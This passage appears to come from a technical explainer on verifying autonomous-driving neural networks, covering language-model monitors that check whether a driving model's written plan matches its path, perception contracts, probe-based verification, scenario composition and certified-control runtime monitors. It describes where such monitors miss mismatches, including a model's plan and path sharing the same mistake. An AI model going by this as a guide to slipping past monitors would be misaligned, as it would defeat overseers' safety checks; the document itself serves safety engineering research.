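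Of the 100 paths with reliable texts, 26 did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning even if the text had no influence on the path.

The researchers compared three kinds of monitor by F1 score, which falls when a monitor misses mismatches or raises false alarms. A monitor that matched fixed phrases to movements scored 0.38. A language model given the text and the path's coordinates scored 0.56 to 0.62, depending on the model. Adding the path's position relative to the lane raised the score to 0.65 to 0.82, mainly because the monitor no longer mistook bends in the road for manoeuvres.

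The best version of the monitor used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. It found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching pairs. It flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones, since most mismatches were harmless. If the car braked hard at every flag, the monitor could create new dangers.

Speed is another difficulty, because Alpamayo-1.5 plans a new path every tenth of a second. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to check a path. A faster model, Jev 1.14, took about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs as mismatches. In a test with a third model, waiting for two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm increased the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 percent, but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88 to 60 percent.

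These results also depend on people having removed the unreliable texts beforehand. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set came with one of those texts. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 generated a written plan to nudge left to overtake, although a car was coming the other way. If the path had followed that plan exactly, a monitor that only compared the text with the path would have raised no alarm.

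## Contracts and runtime checks for a network that cannot be taken apart

If a VLA's text and path contain the same mistake, catching it requires a comparison with the actual road. Engineers can work out in advance how large an error the car can tolerate, or they can check each planned path against sensor data before the car follows it.

### How an error limit becomes a proof

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that a system is safe as long as one part keeps its errors within a stated limit, and then check separately whether that part does.

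For lane keeping, let d be the car's true distance from the centre of the lane, and let e be the error in the estimated distance. At each step the controller removes a fraction k of the estimated offset, while wind or a sloping road pushes the car sideways by w. The next offset is

d − k(d + e) + w = (1 − k)d − ke + w

Suppose the car has D metres to spare on each side, the estimate is never wrong by more than E, and the push is never more than W. If the car is in its lane now, its next offset is at most

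(1 − k)D + kE + W

This is no more than D as long as

E ≤ D − W/k

The simulated Tesla described earlier had 0.668 metres to spare. With k = 0.2 and W = 0.05 metres, the largest tolerable error is 0.668 − 0.25 = 0.418 metres. If the estimate's error never exceeds that limit, a car that starts in its lane never leaves it. The proof doesn't involve the perception network's weights, so the network can be any size.

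The limit can be looser when the car is in the middle of the lane. There, a single estimate could be wrong by 3.09 metres without taking the car over the marking, because the controller acts on only a fifth of the error. A perception contract allows for this. For every true state x, such as the car's position, heading and speed, it gives a set M(x) of permitted estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state the two conditions it has to meet:

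- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the real perception system's estimate is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the car stays safe whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives.

Making M(x) larger makes conformance easier to meet and correctness harder. Engineers can often prove correctness because it depends on geometry and control, but they usually have only data to support conformance, which depends on a neural network and the weather.

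### Building a contract from data

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, built contracts for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera and for a racing drone. The aircraft approaches from 2.3 kilometres away. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation converts them into a position. The procedure is:

1. Choose the number of examples, n = −ln δ / (2ε²). Here ε is the acceptable error in the measured conformance rate, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, n is about 34,500. The researchers used 40,000.
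2. Place the aircraft in random positions and lighting conditions, and record its true and estimated positions.
3. Fit a function that predicts the typical estimate for each true state.
4. Fit a second function that gives a radius around the typical estimate, large enough to include a chosen share of the real estimates, in this case 91 percent.
5. Replace the perception system with the contract and compute every state the aircraft could reach. If some of these are unsafe, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and build a new contract.

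After 12 rounds, the computed states were all safe for the remaining lighting conditions. The researchers then simulated 30 landings in those conditions, and all met the safety requirement. In the removed conditions, eight of ten landings violated it. One of the removed conditions had nearly normal daylight, but glare from the sun's angle made the runway too bright for the network. A contract can therefore help define an operational design domain, including exclusions that a tester might not have thought of.

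The proof holds only if every estimate is within the contract, but the final contract contained only 92.4 percent of estimates. In the 30 landings, it contained 98.6 percent. At ten estimates a second, that would still mean a violation about every seven seconds. A violation needn't cause an accident, and none did in those landings, but the proof doesn't cover what happens after one.

The formula for n also assumes that the contract was fixed before sampling, but Li and colleagues fitted it to the same samples. A fresh set of samples would give a more reliable conformance rate. A larger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the result holds only if the aircraft meets the same mixture of conditions in use as in the samples.

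### Correcting estimates while the car is driving

A contract gives the possible estimates for each true state, but a moving car has only the estimate. Miao and colleagues therefore compute all the true states that could have produced that estimate. If the car seems to be 0.1 metres right of centre and the error may be up to 0.4 metres, it could be anywhere from 0.3 metres left to 0.5 metres right. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these positions.

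The researchers tested this in CARLA on a car that followed another vehicle and kept to its lane. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With exact positions from the simulator, the car completed all of them safely. With two standard networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. In these 33, the car took an average of 2.8 percent longer than with exact positions, so the correction didn't make it safe just by making it drive very slowly.

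Conformance was again the weak point in the 12 remaining failures, where the true state was outside the computed range at some point. Another network, trained on about 5,000 examples, estimated this range, and on test data the range contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time.

The method's proof also assumes that an action safe in the riskiest state is safe in all less risky ones. This is reasonable for following a car, because braking for the nearest position that car might be in also works if it is farther away. It's less reasonable for steering, because a car that might be near either edge of its lane can't steer away from one without moving towards the other.

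### When there is no estimate to limit

A purely direct network outputs only a steering command or a path, so there is no position estimate whose error a contract could limit. Networks such as UniAD also output positions, but the path may not depend on them, so limiting the position errors doesn't limit the errors in the path.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied a network from Audi that turns a camera image into the next point and direction for the car to follow. One requirement was that it should never suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over millions of pixels, and the whole network was too large to verify. They got round both problems as follows:

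1. Choose a layer near the output, and call its activations z.
2. Train a detector on z to recognise images in which the road bends right. This is a probe, as described earlier, but it can be a small neural network rather than a linear function.
3. Record the lowest and highest value of each activation over the training images and, where necessary, of the difference between neighbouring activations. Let S be the set of all z within these ranges.
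4. Have a solver search S for any z that makes the detector report a right bend and also makes the remaining layers steer to the far left.
5. If there is none, the property holds throughout S. While the car is driving, raise a warning whenever the activations leave S.

The solver doesn't have to analyse the earlier layers, because it considers every z in S regardless of which image might produce it. Using data from a stretch of German motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network would not suggest the far left when the detector reported a right bend. They could not prove the same for going straight ahead, and suspected that the network itself was at fault.

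If the detector reports a bend that isn't there, the solver has extra cases to rule out, which makes the proof harder to obtain but no less valid. The proof doesn't cover images in which the detector misses a bend. If γ is the share of all images where this happens, Cheng and colleagues' guarantee applies with probability 1 − γ.

That number can be misleading. Suppose 2 percent of images show a right bend and the detector misses one in ten of them. Then γ is 0.2 percent, and the guarantee covers 99.8 percent of all images but only 90 percent of those that show a right bend.

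The bends the detector misses may also be the most dangerous ones, because the detector and the path depend on the same features. If fog makes the early layers represent a bend as a straight road, the detector misses the bend and the car is likely to steer badly. The method can verify how the network turns features into a path, but engineers still have to test whether the features are right.

For some other properties, such as whether there was traffic in the neighbouring lanes, the detector did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the network had discarded this information before the last layers because its output didn't depend on it. If so, the method can't verify any requirement about those vehicles. The detector's failure is still a useful warning that the path may not take them into account.

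### Dividing the drive into scenarios

Engineers can also divide the drive instead of the network. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, trained a separate controller for each of five kinds of track segment on a simulated racing circuit. For each segment, they proved that a car entering within a certain region gets through safely and leaves in a region from which it can enter any other segment, so the car is safe on every track made of those segments, in any order. Another network recognises the type of segment, and the proof accounts for its mistakes.

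Watson, Alur and colleagues extended this approach to larger perception networks in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025). They measured how often a network gives each wrong answer in each environment, then combined these error rates with a model of the controller and the vehicle's movement. From this they calculated the probability of failure without analysing the network itself.

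One of their systems, TaxiNet, steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 percent of bright images but only 54 percent of dark ones. The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line over two periods of 20 steps each, assuming at least a 90 percent chance that it starts on the line and pointing along it.

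| Lighting in the two periods | Probability of failure (%) |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0 |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3 |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8 |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1 |
| Error rates from all images combined | 30.7 |

The combined figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in good light and far too low for one that taxis only in the dark. Averaging over all conditions hides the most useful finding, that this system should not operate in the dark.

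The order of scenarios matters too. In the other case study, a simulated model car had a 33.8 percent chance of failing on four left turns in a row, but a 51.4 percent chance on a right turn, two straights and a left turn. Right turns and straights were much safer by themselves, so the car probably came out of them in a bad position for the left turn. Testing each segment from an ideal starting position could have missed this.

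If the order isn't known in advance, Watson and colleagues look for a condition that holds before and after every scenario, provided the car hasn't failed. If each scenario then fails with a probability of at most ε, the probability of failure over k scenarios in any order is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For tracks made of right turns and straights, ε was 0.13, which gives a bound of 75 percent after ten segments. Including left turns raised ε to 0.74 and the bound to 93 percent after only two segments. For straights alone, the bound was zero for any track length. An ε of 0.01 still gives a bound of 63 percent after 100 scenarios, so a useful guarantee for a long drive needs an extremely small ε.

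Watson and colleagues warn against taking these probabilities literally, because their models are highly simplified. For a car, the most important simplification may be the assumption that perception errors depend only on the current state and environment. If a network has a 10 percent chance of misjudging its position at each step, the model puts the chance of ten errors in a row at one in ten billion. On a real road, a patch of glare can easily cause ten in a row.

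### Testing whether the assumptions still hold

All these guarantees depend on error rates from one set of conditions. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, estimate how likely those rates are to apply in a new environment. They first use the original data to calculate a range for each error rate, and find the lowest probability of safety for any rates within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the same ranges. The result states both probabilities, for example "we are 70 percent confident that the system is safe at least 58 percent of the time".

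In a simple simulated task, a vehicle had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The original analysis guaranteed success at least 58 percent of the time. In four tests under unchanged conditions, the vehicle always succeeded, and the method's confidence that the analysis's assumptions held was between 65 and 78 percent. In ten tests with a constant error added to the estimates, success fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 percent, and the confidence was zero every time. The method therefore recognised large changes reliably, but Peper and colleagues left out the harder cases, smaller shifts that they could not clearly classify.

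The confidence is also a median over small regions of the vehicle's possible positions, so nearly half the regions could have much lower values without changing it. For example, the median might stay the same even if perception got much worse near a junction. A car also has far more possible states than the systems in these examples. Dividing a 12 by 12 square into 576 tiles produced a model with about 16,000 transitions. Larger tiles make the model smaller but can make the guarantee useless. In one comparison, doubling the width of the tiles lowered the guaranteed probability of success from 99.98 to 3.6 percent.

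### Making the planner supply evidence

Engineers don't need to analyse the network if they can check every action before the car carries it out. A separate monitor with its own perception system could do this. But *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that such a monitor can't meet all three of its requirements: being simple enough to verify, stepping in whenever there is danger, and not stepping in otherwise. In falling snow, a simple monitor would either brake for snowflakes or ignore so many laser reflections that it missed a motorcycle. Telling snowflakes from a motorcycle takes complicated software, which is hard to verify.

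Their alternative, certified control, requires the main system to find the evidence. Along with each action, it sends the monitor a certificate containing selected sensor readings. The monitor only has to check that these readings are enough to show the action is safe. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, just as multiplying two numbers is easier than factoring their product. Each sensor signs its data cryptographically, so a faulty planner can choose which readings to send but can't forge them.

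To drive straight ahead, the main system has to show that the lane is clear up to the car's stopping distance. It removes the lidar points that it attributes to snow and sends a selection of the rest. The monitor checks three things:

- **Distance:** no point is closer than the stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

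If an obstacle is wider and taller than the largest permitted gaps, at least one of the points must fall on it. That point would be closer than the stopping distance, so the monitor would reject the certificate. If the main system had left out the points on the obstacle, the monitor would reject the certificate because of the resulting gap.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car. The monitor accepted certificates when confetti, used to simulate snow, fell in front of the car. When the researchers used thin cables to represent fallen branches and made the planner mistake them for snow, the monitor rejected the certificates. They also proved by hand that the monitor's 32 lines of code carry out these checks correctly. The main system's lidar software had 2,162 lines, although all but 98 were in general-purpose libraries.

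The permitted gap determines the narrowest obstacle the certificate can rule out. *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives an example that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres and at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles an hour. At 96 metres, that rules out a car but not a motorcycle. If the limit scales with distance, it would be about 38 centimetres at 40 metres, and a child standing sideways could be narrower than that.

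The certificate also covers only the lane. At the crossing described at the start, the certificate would be valid while the pedestrian waited at the kerb, even though the law requires the car to stop for them. The lidar points contain no information about right of way.

### Certificates for lane markings

For lane keeping, the certificate contains the camera image and the curves that the main system identified as the lane's edges. The monitor first checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US freeway. It then uses conventional image processing to check that the image has bright lines or edges where the curves should be.

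Jackson and colleagues ran this monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that finds lanes with a neural network. The monitor caught several wrong lane estimates, which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected some correct estimates because a lane line had faded or queuing cars covered it. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, too slow for a production car. The monitor has 325 lines of code, and the researchers had not formally verified it.

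In one video, a Tesla on Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier, apparently because it mistook a band of sunlight on the barrier for a lane marking. The geometric check rejected that image, but a better-placed reflection might have passed. The researchers therefore added lidar points to the certificate to show that the lines were on the ground. In a test, the monitor rejected a line of tape that looked right to the camera but was raised above the floor. However, the main system also calculated where the ground was, and the monitor had no evidence that this calculation was correct, so an error in it could make a raised line appear to be on the road.

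Jackson and colleagues consider end-to-end networks a poor fit for certified control, because they expect a planner to be able to justify its actions. This may be too pessimistic for simple requirements. The lidar certificate is evidence about the road, not about the planner's reasons, so a separate program could choose the lidar points for whatever path the network proposes. The monitor wouldn't have to trust that program either, but the car would brake unnecessarily whenever the program failed to find good evidence.

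### False alarms, shared sensors and nowhere safe to stop

Even very rare false alarms add up. If the monitor checks ten certificates a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, each car brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet that drives two million miles a week at an average of 20 miles an hour would have about 3,600 false alarms a week. Relaxing the monitor's limits reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more real obstacles.

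Certified control still relies on the sensors. A signature proves that a reading came from the lidar unit, but the reading can still be wrong. If the main system and the monitor depend on the same unit, a fault in it can give both wrong data. An independent safety stack has its own sensors and software and can brake the car. The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off before the Tempe crash, was close to such a stack. The path-checking layer in Waymo's current cars would qualify only if it detects objects independently, and Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it does.

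After rejecting an action, the car has to do something else. In a design called Simplex, a simple, well-tested controller takes over from the complex one. The Boeing 777 has a similar backup, based on the control laws of the older 747. The takeover has to happen while the simple controller can still keep the vehicle safe, so engineers first have to work out the states from which it can do so.

That controller could stop the car approaching the crossing just by braking, as long as it started early enough. But a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision, and the robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco's junctions during the power cut became obstacles. Jackson and colleagues accept that certified control is harder to justify when intervening is dangerous. Halfway through a merge, both stopping and continuing may be unsafe, so the monitor would have to check before the merge began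 that the car could either complete it or return to its own lane. That depends partly on what the drivers behind will do, and a lidar reading provides no evidence of that.
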